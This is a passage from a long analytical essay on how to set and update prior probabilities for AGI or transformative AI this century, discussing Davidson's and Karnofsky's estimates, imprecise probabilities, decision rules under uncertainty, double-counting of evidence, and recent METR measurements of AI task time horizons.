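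The remaining rows run from 7% to 33%, close to the 5% to 35% that Davidson gets from his low and high estimates. The choice of comparison is not completely arbitrary, because we can give reasons against some classes, some of them decisive. But those reasons are not nearly enough to narrow the range to a single number.

### Can reasonable people start from different priors?

Suppose two people know all these arguments, and one settles on 7% and the other on 33%. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to any claim, so at least one of them has made a mistake. Permissivists think both could be rational.

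Roger White objects to permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If the evidence allowed either of two opposite conclusions, he argues, taking a pill that gave you one of them at random would be as good a way to form a belief as thinking about the evidence. A permissivist can answer that people have different standards for judging evidence, such as how far they trust analogies. Someone who trusts their own standards has good reason to refuse the pill, because it might give them the belief those standards reject.

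This dispute affects the burden of proof. If permissivism is true, Karnofsky can defend a prior of 20% by showing that it is reasonable. But a sceptic who starts at 5% may be reasonable too, and could then fairly ask for stronger evidence. To say that the sceptic asks for too much, Karnofsky would have to show that starting at 5% is a mistake. He has good arguments against people who start at 1 in 10,000 on the grounds that there are many centuries or that researchers have failed for decades, but those arguments do not rule out 5%.

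### The case against a single number

Hájek and another philosopher, Jeremy Strasser, reviewed a version of Davidson's report that gave a 7.3% chance of AGI by 2036. They objected that this precision, "including a decimal place!", hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the inputs. They preferred a wider range, and added that one might think no precise probability is permissible. That last view differs from permissivism, which lets different people hold different precise probabilities. Davidson says in the published report that only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful, which addresses the decimal place but not the deeper objection.

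The alternative is an imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. As Weatherson explains in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2016), the person is more confident of one claim than another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability. When new evidence comes in, the person updates each function separately.

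Suppose someone's set of probabilities for AGI this century contains every value from 5% to 35%. They consider AGI more likely than rolling a double six (about 3%) and less likely than getting heads on a fair coin. But they don't consider it more likely than rolling a six on one die, less likely, or equally likely, because the chance of a six, about 17%, falls inside their range.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who also reviewed Davidson's report, wants to distinguish a coin that we know to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. If we use a single probability, the natural figure for heads is 1/2 in both cases. Defenders of precise probabilities can reply that the difference appears as soon as we toss the coins. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but by Laplace's rule it has risen to 11/12 for the other. Evidence can similarly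 change the weights on the rules in Davidson's mixture. This is a good reply if the question is how we should learn, but it is less helpful if we have to act before learning anything more, because a bet on either coin is equally attractive under a single probability.

Weatherson offers a more technical reason for imprecision, using the example of someone who receives an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and tries to judge whether it is periodic. No method seems likely to get this right for every sequence. Yet Gordon Belot proved that anyone who has a single probability function, and stays open to changing their mind, must be certain that their probability will eventually reach the correct side of 50% and stay there. Weatherson argues that a person with a set of probability functions can avoid this overconfidence. Because the example depends on endless data, it supports allowing imprecise beliefs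 in general more than it supports having an imprecise belief about AGI.

Imprecise probabilities are partly arbitrary too, since it is hard to say why a range should stop at 5% and not 4%. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, admits this but considers the boundaries of a range less arbitrary than a single number. That seems right for a moderate range, but a range can be too wide to be useful. If it includes priors as close to zero as you like, no finite amount of evidence can lift the bottom of the range above zero.

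Halpern also suspects that Davidson's range leaves out relevant factors. If ten clever people looked for more, he says, they would probably find some. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival to stop it from building AGI first. Davidson agreed that he had probably missed such factors and called his results one perspective on the question.

### Two ways to decide

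Halpern considers Davidson's central estimate about as reasonable as any other single estimate. His main complaint is that Davidson does not consider how anyone would use the estimate. If we plan to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, we can average several probability functions into one. But averaging discards information about how confident we are, and Halpern prefers a rule that keeps it. His rule minimises weighted regret, where an action's regret is how much worse it does than the best available alternative.

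In his reply to Halpern, Davidson compares the two rules with an invented decision about whether to invest in AI safety research.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we give equal weight to five views. On four of them AGI is certainly far away, and on the other it is certainly near. Averaging gives a 1 in 5 chance that AGI is near, so the expected payoff from investing is

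$$\frac{1}{5}\times 3+\frac{4}{5}\times 0=0.6$$

Not investing pays 1 whatever happens, so a person who maximises expected payoff does not invest.

To apply Halpern's rule, we find the largest regret for each action. If AGI is far away, investing yields 1 less than not investing. If AGI is near, not investing yields 2 less than investing. Investing has the smaller maximum regret, so we choose it under Halpern's rule. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes a third rule, called maximality, under which we prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected payoff on every view in the set. Neither action has the higher expected payoff on all five views, so maximality permits either choice.

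When the views are not equally credible, Halpern's rule multiplies the regret on each view by that view's weight. If evidence reduced the weight of the view that AGI is near to less than half the weight of each other view, the weighted regret of not investing would fall below 1, and the rule would no longer recommend investing.

Davidson suggests that Halpern's rule may favour preparing for AGI more often than expected payoff does, because it guards against the worst case. Whether it does depends on the payoffs. If needless investment had a payoff of −2 instead of 0, its regret would be 3, and both rules would favour not investing.

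Halpern's rule also ignores how many views agree. With 99 equally weighted views on which AGI is far away and one on which it is near, the rule would still recommend investing, although the average chance would be only 1%. The advantage is that nobody can change the answer by adding near-copies of a favourite reference class. But a single extreme view can determine the decision, so the choice of which views to include matters even more.

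### Should governments use these estimates?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify such a probability. The first is to use past cases, but no earlier event is similar enough. The second is to use a theory, but there is no reliable one for AI. For asteroids, by contrast, scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

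They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to explain to people why it restricts their freedom, and that a liberal democracy should not base restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If permissivism is true, a prior for AGI is such a belief.

Their argument applies only partly to the arrival of AGI. They say that past transformations, such as the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI, which directly challenges Davidson's use of them. That claim seems too strong. The record of scientific fields is at least a reason not to give a serious field a negligible chance of success over 144 years. But Davidson also considers his evidence weak, so the disagreement is mostly about whether weak evidence is better than none.

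Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections applies only to very small probabilities. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. This is a serious problem for anyone distinguishing a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not for a range of 5% to 35%. They also accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, although they think definitions of AGI are too vague or too easy to satisfy. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events, a practice Scott Alexander defends in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

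Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends forecasters by arguing that calling a risk something like "negligible" is already a claim about probability. She argues that the same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point: if the estimates are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to justify confidence that restrictions would do harm.

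One advantage of using numbers is that they can expose inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, as an error in Hickman's own example shows. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total risk.

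A government that refuses to put a number on the chance of AGI this century must still decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose that preparing would cost 1 billion dollars and save 50 billion if AGI arrived this century. A government that wants the highest expected payoff and decides not to prepare acts as if the chance were below 2%. This does not answer the argument about legitimacy, since a government can act on an implied number without being able to justify it, but the decision not to prepare also needs a justification.

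Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates, which is good advice for anyone with an imprecise prior. The preparation above is worth its cost at every probability from 5% to 35%, so there is no need to choose one. If it would save only 2 billion dollars, it would not be worth its cost anywhere in that range. The exact probability matters only when the savings fall between these two cases. For example, if preparing would save 5 billion dollars, the government should do it if the probability is above 20%.

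### How high is a range?

A range of 5% to 35% is high compared with 1 in 1,000, since even 5% is 50 times greater. That is enough to remove a strong presumption against transformative AI this century, if we treat AGI as a fair stand-in for it. The whole range is below 50%, so the general reasons do not make AGI more likely than not. A prior of 20% remains a reasonable starting point, but the reasons do not clearly favour it over 10%.

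The burden of proof also becomes a range. Reaching Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 from a prior of 35%, but 38 from a prior of 5%. "Somewhat likely" fairly describes a 35% chance, but few people would use it for a 5% chance.

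## Do the general reasons point to AI, and are they independent of AI evidence?

The 5% to 35% range is for AGI, but Karnofsky's claim also covered "something equally momentous". That addition makes his claim easier to defend, since any change on that scale would make it true, but less informative about AI.

Forecasts like this predate AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams studied how quickly coal production doubled and extended the pattern to technology and even to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams knew nothing about AI, so it is possible to expect a transformation for reasons independent of it. But his reasons gave no indication of what the transformation would be. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge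 was also more confident that a transformation was coming than about how it would happen, which he called "not important".

### From a transformation to AI

For a forecast of AI, that question is essential. We can split the probability into two factors:

$$P(\text{transformative AI}) = P(\text{a transformation}) \times \text{AI's share}$$

AI's share is the probability that AI would be the cause if a transformation came.

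Most of Karnofsky's reasons bear only on the first factor. They would hold even in a world with the same economic history where nobody had ever tried to build a thinking machine. The economy would still have grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined, and growth would still be too fast to last another 80 centuries. Science would plausibly still have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the others. Because these facts don't depend on AI research, we can't use them to estimate AI's share. Karnofsky's other main reason, that people began working on AI less than a century ago, does concern AI.

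The table shows three ways to set the share, supposing that some transformation has a 20% chance of happening this century.

| Way to set AI's share | Share | Transformative AI this century |
|---|---|---|
| Treat ten candidate technologies alike | 10% | 2% |
| Compare a yearly chance of 1/300 for AGI with 1/130 for any transformative technology | 43% | 9% |
| Ask which fields are growing fastest today | 65% | 13% |

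The ten candidates come from Davidson, who supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020. We can treat them alike without knowing anything about AI, but AI's share then depends on how we draw up the list. If we count gene editing and artificial organs as one technology instead of two, AI's share goes up.

The second row uses Davidson's central first-trial probability for AGI and the limit he derived from past transformations. He did not intend the two figures for this purpose, and they give only a very imprecise share. The share falls to 13% at the bottom of his preferred range for the first-trial probability, 1/1,000, and rises to an impossible 130% at the top, 1/100. Davidson can accept this conflict because he treats all his limits as merely suggestive, but anyone calculating AI's share has to resolve it.

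The 65% is Erdil's figure. It may well be the best of the three, but it uses evidence about AI.

One theory of growth also helps narrow the list. If new ideas drive growth and ideas come from minds, a growth explosion would need many more minds or much better ones. AI, a much larger population, or people with enhanced intelligence might supply them, but fusion power and cheaper space travel would not. World population growth is slowing, which leaves AI and enhancement as the main candidates. Fisher and Severini report Bostrom's argument that biology could also produce superintelligence but would be limited by its neurons, since transistors are tens of millions of times faster. This speed difference favours AI, but Davidson leaves such comparisons between computers and brains out of his prior.

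This argument is the best general reason for giving AI a large share, perhaps more than half, but it applies only to explosions of economic growth. A nuclear war or a permanent world government could be equally momentous without any new minds. The argument also shows only that AI would be a suitable cause, not that anyone can build it this century.

### Growth when machines can replace workers

The economic models that predict explosive growth already assume something about AI. We can see where with a standard equation for output:

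$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology in the whole economy, *K* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *L* is the number of workers. If *L* is constant, each extra machine adds less than the one before because, as Davidson explains, the workers are eventually fully occupied running the machines they already have. In the long run, output then grows 1.5 times as fast as technology. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by about 20% a year, roughly fifteen times the rate that produces 2% growth in this model.

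Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Extra machines no longer run short of people to operate them, and the equation becomes

$$Y = AK$$

If people invest a fraction *s* of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

$$sA - \delta$$

With *s* at 25%, δ at 5% and *A* at 1/3, the economy grows by about 3.3% a year. If *A* rises to 1.4, only about a fourfold improvement in technology, the economy grows by 30% a year and continues at that rate even if technology never improves again. If the machines also do research, *A* keeps rising and growth accelerates.

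The two equations differ only in their assumptions about what machines can do. Davidson finds that many models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. He also describes a new version of the old feedback loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Both arguments describe what would happen if such AI existed, without estimating how likely it is to exist.

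Suppose there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to replace workers in time, and that this would give explosive growth a 50% chance this century. Without such machines, its chance is 1%. The overall chance is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 10.8\%$$

If the chance of such machines is 2% instead, the overall chance falls to about 2%. Nearly all of the original 10.8% therefore came from the premise about AI, so citing that figure as a separate reason to expect AI would be circular.

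Karnofsky relies on the same premise when he suggests that the lack of acceleration over the last 200 years could be a "blip". He thinks new technology could soon restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. How likely this is depends on how likely that technology is, and the main candidate is AI.

Davidson makes one argument that does not need the premise: growth has increased greatly before and may do so again. But this argument does not support any particular probability or favour AI over any other cause.

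The economic models are still useful against the objection that AGI may arrive but no technology could make the economy grow by 30% a year. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the models are wrong.

### What forecasters in 2021 already knew

The reasons that do concern AI have a different problem, because the people who put numbers on them had already seen what AI could do. Davidson published his prior in March 2021, the year after OpenAI trained GPT-3, and one version of it uses GPT-3 as a data point. Karnofsky mixes general evidence with AI evidence more openly. He says there are many signs of an unusual century even before we consider specific arguments about AI, but his examples include AI models that compete with humans at recognising speech and classifying images.

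Philosophers discuss a related difficulty as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the extra shift, and physicists rightly took this as support for the theory. But it is hard to represent that support with Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

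If we already know the evidence *E*, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory *H* is true. The fraction is then 1, so *E* does not change the probability of *H*.

A common solution is to ask how probable the evidence would have seemed to someone who did not have it. Davidson, for example, imagines a person who has been in isolation since 1956. This person has not heard of GPT-3, so its abilities can still count as evidence when the isolation ends.

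Nobody has been in isolation, so someone who knows about GPT-3 has to guess what an isolated person would think. Davidson says that he sometimes adjusted his inputs until both the inputs and the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but what seems reasonable to a person in 2021 depends partly on what they know about AI.

The rules of the isolation are also flexible. Davidson tells the isolated person that AI became a serious field, and he also gives them the image-recognition result he uses to compare computing power with research, though he admits that this step is "not strictly allowed". If we kept adding facts in this way, the isolated person would eventually know as much as everyone else. We can't use the thought experiment to decide which evidence belongs in the prior, but it is useful because it makes the forecaster list the evidence they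 include.

Even the permitted messages contain evidence about progress in AI. If the isolated person hears that thousands of researchers have joined the field and that companies are spending millions of dollars on a single system, they will suspect that the work is going well. Davidson acknowledges that rapid growth in the number of researchers is evidence of progress and that his models leave this evidence out. He also says that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investments give promising results, so anyone who forecasts such a run is already assuming some success.

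Belief in AGI could also drive the spending. Fisher and Severini argue that this belief reinforces itself, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable compete to build it first. The isolated person could not tell from the amount spent whether AI was working well or investors only expected it to.

Even the choice of AI as a subject was not neutral, because Davidson was writing for an organisation that had already made the risks of advanced AI one of its main concerns. If AI research had faded away in the 1970s, probably nobody would have calculated a prior for AGI in 2021. Choosing a promising field distorts its prior if the field's promise makes a high first-trial probability seem more natural, but not if the forecaster would give the same inputs to an equally ambitious field that looked hopeless.

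It is hard to say which way this knowledge biased the result. Davidson had seen AI systems improve, but he had also seen 64 years of failure, which may have made him too cautious. The computer scientists in the 1972 survey knew nothing of GPT-3, and 59% of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within 50 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's calendar-year rule would have given AGI only a 14% chance over the same period. The computer scientists were not neutral, since they had seen the AI of their own time, and many were too optimistic. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that 1/300 is high only because Davidson knew how AI had developed.

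Past technologies could provide a better test. Davidson proposed two such tests but left both for future work. One would apply his method to what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, and the other would count how many of the wildest technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 came true. These tests could have the same problem as the prior, because knowing that aeroplanes succeeded could affect which inputs seem reasonable for an aeroplane in 1890. Researchers could reduce this bias by drawing up the list of technologies from documents of the time and fixing a rule for choosing inputs before looking at any particular technology.

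The device works best for the simplest facts. Anyone can count the years since 1956 and confirm that AGI has not arrived. It works less well for computing power, but that matters little for this century because including computing power and research raises Davidson's estimate for 2100 only slightly. Hindsight could most distort the first-trial probability, which affects that estimate far more than computing power and research do.

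### Counting the same evidence twice

If we know exactly what went into the prior, we can avoid using it again. The same care is necessary with several general reasons, because they may all depend on one underlying fact. Suppose that two signs, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, both favour a claim *H*. Their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

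The second fraction measures how much *E*<sub>2</sub> adds for someone who already knows *E*<sub>1</sub>.

Karnofsky lists recent economic growth and recent scientific progress as separate signs that this century is special. His prior that this is the most important century is 1 in 1,000. Suppose each sign, taken alone, is ten times as probable in the most important century as in others. If we multiply the two ratios, we get 100, and the probability rises to about 9%.

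But science is one of the main causes of modern growth, so a century with rapid growth will usually have rapid scientific progress too. Suppose that, given rapid growth, the probability of rapid scientific progress is 90% in the most important century and 75% in others. The second ratio is then only 1.2, the combined ratio is 12, and the final probability is 1.2%. Ignoring the overlap made the result more than seven times too high. Karnofsky does not multiply his signs in this way, but a reader who becomes more confident with each item on his list may be making the same mistake.

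Someone can also count the same evidence twice, first in the prior and then in the update. When Davidson counts research effort instead of calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from about 4% to about 8%, roughly doubling the odds, because AI research has been growing unusually fast. If someone starts from the 8% and doubles the odds again for the same growth, they get about 15%. Davidson warns of a similar error. If people already had fast growth in mind when they chose the first-trial probability for a calendar year, they should give more weight to the calendar-year version.

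Overlap is harder to notice when the same estimates appear in several reports. In Davidson's central estimate, 30% of the initial weight goes to versions that use computing power. These rely on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending, and half of that weight also uses her estimate of the computation in evolution. Davidson suggests that readers who find Cotra's forecast of AGI convincing should move their probabilities towards it. To avoid counting her estimates twice, they would need to remove them from the prior first or make a smaller move.

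Davidson later describes Cotra's probability of about 80% for transformative AI by 2100 as broadly consistent with plausible priors, citing his own work on them. He had used her forecasts in that work, so the agreement is not fully independent. The agreement is also very loose, since moving from a prior of 20% to 80% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16.

Expert surveys may also share a source with historical arguments. Bostrom rejected attempts to derive the date of superintelligence from exponential curves and used surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini think the experts had probably absorbed the same ideas. They point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. This is a good reason to doubt that the respondents were typical, but it does not show why they answered as they did.

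People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the evidence. Davidson gives the example of a red button. It is equally likely that the button never makes a sound or that each press has a 50% chance of making one. Someone who ignores the results will give every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in the first three presses. But that chance cannot exceed 50%, because they are 50% sure that the button never makes a sound. To be consistent, they must become more confident that it is silent after each silent press. Davidson's rules for forecasting AGI lose weight in the same way when AGI does not arrive, so forecasters should not also give a rule a low initial weight because it predicted AGI too early. That would count the same evidence twice.

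### Is the disagreement really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that the evidence about AI does not settle the question by itself. They think people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they disagree about the history of technology, rather than about technical facts. If the evidence about AI did settle the question, there would be little reason to separate the two kinds of evidence carefully.

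They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics, and divide each into a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists consider a transformation inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, while weak skeptics make long-range predictions but expect slower progress. By these definitions, Karnofsky is a weak transformationalist.

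According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much history a forecast should use, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove any of the answers. In their view, anyone who expects AGI soon has a high argumentative burden, because they must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will continue to work much as it has, and that technology will keep improving exponentially.

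The burden is lower than they suggest for the forecasts discussed here. Davidson needs the first assumption, and he needs past research to be some guide to future research. But his calendar-year rule does not need exponential progress, because it gives AGI a chance of arriving each year even if the number of researchers never grows. Strong transformationalists have to be certain of every assumption, but someone who gives AGI a 20% chance can seriously doubt all of them.

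Skeptics also make assumptions about history. The physicist Theodore Modis has long argued that growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis had called the forecast notional, but the error shows that it is hard to tell from the curve alone when growth will stop.

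Fisher and Severini base their conclusion on a close reading of prominent authors, which is a good way to find hidden assumptions but can't measure how much each one matters. Some of the skeptical arguments they describe are also technical, such as the worry that AI systems will get worse if they learn mostly from AI-written text. And forecasters have changed their minds about AI faster than they have probably changed their views of history, including the industrial revolution. In 2026, after AI had improved a lot, superforecasters gave AGI by about the middle of the century roughly twice the chance they had given a similar event in 2022.

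The best reason to keep the two stages apart is that we can then find out where a disagreement comes from. Suppose one person gives transformative AI this century a probability of 67% and another gives it 5%. The first started at 20% and thinks the evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the second also started at 20%, he must think the same evidence is nearly five times as probable if transformative AI is not coming, and the two should talk about AI. If he instead agrees about the ratio of 8, he must have started at about 0.7%, and they should discuss reference classes and economic history rather than the latest model.

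This only requires the two people to use the same list of what belongs in the first stage, so the prior need not be completely free of AI evidence. A fact such as the growth of computing power can go in either stage, as long as both people put it in the same one. They could also use their answers to test Fisher and Severini's theory. If the theory is right, most of the gap between transformationalists and skeptics should appear in the numbers they write down before looking at AI.

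## How much does the starting point matter once AI evidence is admitted?

Moving from Davidson's prior of 20% to Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds requires evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of 8. People whose prior for transformative AI is one of the low figures for this being the most important century need far stronger evidence to reach the same estimate.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach two thirds | Greatest chance the evidence can have had if transformative AI is not coming |
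|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 20 million | 1 in 20 million |

The last column follows from the definition of a likelihood ratio. The probability of seeing the evidence if transformative AI is coming can't exceed 1, so for the ratio to be 2,000, the probability of seeing it if transformative AI isn't coming must be at most 1 in 2,000.

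A few years of surprisingly fast progress could produce a ratio of 8. A ratio of 2,000 is much harder to reach, because we would have to be almost sure that the progress has no ordinary explanation, such as AI that excels at some kinds of work and stalls on the rest. For a ratio of 20 million, we would have to consider every such explanation about as unlikely as flipping 24 heads in a row.

As a yardstick, MacAskill uses a randomised medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, which gives a ratio of about 3. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. At about 3 per trial, the first row of the table requires about two independent trials, the second about seven and the third about sixteen. MacAskill saw little reason to give the case for living at the hinge of history much more weight than one such trial, because it consisted of informal arguments that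 few outsiders had examined. A ratio of 3 would raise a prior of 20% to 43%, but a prior of 1 in 1,000 only to about 3 in 1,000.

### A stranger's name

Ordinary evidence can have a ratio in the millions. In *strong evidence is common*, Xu gives the example of telling someone that his name is Mark Xu. At most one person in a million has that name, yet the listener would probably accept a bet at odds of 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. Moving from 1 in a million to 20 to 1 after hearing one sentence takes a ratio of 20 million, the same as in the last row of the table.

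Someone introducing themselves as Mark Xu is such strong evidence of their name because people with other names so rarely give that one. Suppose that one person in twenty lies about their name and picks a false one at random from a million names. Someone who isn't Mark Xu then has a 1 in 20 million chance of claiming to be.

A prediction of transformative AI this century is weaker evidence than someone stating their own name. Even if transformative AI is not coming this century, people could sincerely predict it because they have extended a trend too far, sell AI, or want their own work to matter. These mistakes all lead to the same prediction, whereas someone lying about their name has a million to choose from. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, is roughly right that strong evidence is easy to find for questions with tiny priors and mostly honest sources, such as people's names, but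 that much everyday evidence is weak.

In a comment on Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff imagines that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence. Inspecting the licence can never make you more than 99.9% sure who is holding it. He concludes that it is easier to find evidence that makes an unlikely idea worth considering than evidence that makes a plausible idea nearly certain. That helps Karnofsky, because he claims a probability of only two thirds. In another comment, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warns against ignoring the overlap between many small pieces of evidence. This is a particular danger with AI because test scores, company revenues and expert opinion tend to rise together.

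Xu's example shows that evidence can overcome a prior of 1 in 10 million, but not that the evidence about AI is strong enough to do so.

### When the whole argument may be mistaken

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote about the opposite case, in which experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One of their examples was the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument,

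$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals.

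The same doubt limits how far evidence can raise a low prior. Suppose the evidence seems *R* times as probable if transformative AI is coming, but there is a chance *e* that we have misunderstood the subject so badly that we would have found the evidence just as convincing either way. If the evidence was certain to appear given transformative AI, the real likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-e}{R}+e}$$

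which can never exceed 1/*e*. A 1% chance of such a mistake caps the ratio at 100, however impressive the evidence looks.

| Prior | Apparent ratio | No chance of a mistake | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 67% | 65% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 million | 67% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

Nobody has an argument about the next 74 years that is 99.9% certain to be free of serious mistakes. Even a small doubt of this kind stops someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 from getting anywhere near a probability of two thirds, though it hardly affects someone who starts at 20%. This is the main reason the prior matters so much in Karnofsky's dispute with his critics.

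The argument for a very low prior can be mistaken too. Suppose someone is 95% sure that counting centuries is the right way to set a prior for transformative AI, and gives a 5% chance to Davidson's 20% being right instead. The weighted average is about 1%, which lowers the likelihood ratio needed to reach a probability of two thirds from 20 million to about 200. The uneventful past cancelled the effect of giving Ord's rule some weight in this way, but it takes little weight away from Davidson's prior. Keeping a prior of 1 in 10 million therefore requires being almost certain of the method that produced it.

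### How Karnofsky used the prior in 2021

Karnofsky based his two-thirds estimate mainly on a survey of AI researchers and his colleague Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, rather than multiplying Davidson's odds by 8. Cotra estimated how much computation an AI model as big as a human brain would need to learn the hardest things people do, then forecast when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

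| Forecast | By 2036 | Even chance by | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, as Karnofsky read it | 20% | 2060 | 70% |
| Biological anchors, best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Biological anchors, range Cotra thought defensible | 2–45% | 2040–2090 | 60–90% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | After 2100 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | 2060 | 67% |

These forecasts predate nearly everything that today's AI systems can do. Karnofsky had reservations about the survey even then. He saw signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about the question, and he compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

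In 2022 two volunteers, Simon and Vasco, looked for weaknesses in Karnofsky's reasoning. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, they fitted curves to the survey, biological anchors and Davidson's prior, then combined them in several ways. The curves gave a probability of transformative AI by 2100 of between 18% and 80%, and Simon and Vasco considered two thirds reasonable. For 2060 the curves gave only 11% to 42%, less than Karnofsky's 50%. They asked him to define transformative AI more clearly and to say how much weight he gave each source.

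Their own weights were 65% for biological anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for Davidson. They gave more weight to forecasts with narrower fitted curves, which favors confident forecasts whether or not the confidence is justified. Averaging also misuses Davidson's prior, because it is a starting point for updating rather than a forecast to combine with the other two.

It is harder to say how large that update should have been. Cotra's model projects how cheap computing will become and assumes that enough of it will produce transformative AI, so it would have given a date this century even if brain-sized models turned out to be useless for research. A reader in 2021 who doubted that assumption had little reason to move far from 20%. Experience since then is more direct evidence about the assumption.

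### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March the record had already risen from about five hours to about twelve, and that her forecast felt much too conservative.

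In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is the top of the range Cotra had considered likely, but METR has since added longer tasks, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

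The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model with an estimated horizon of about twelve hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the recorded times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

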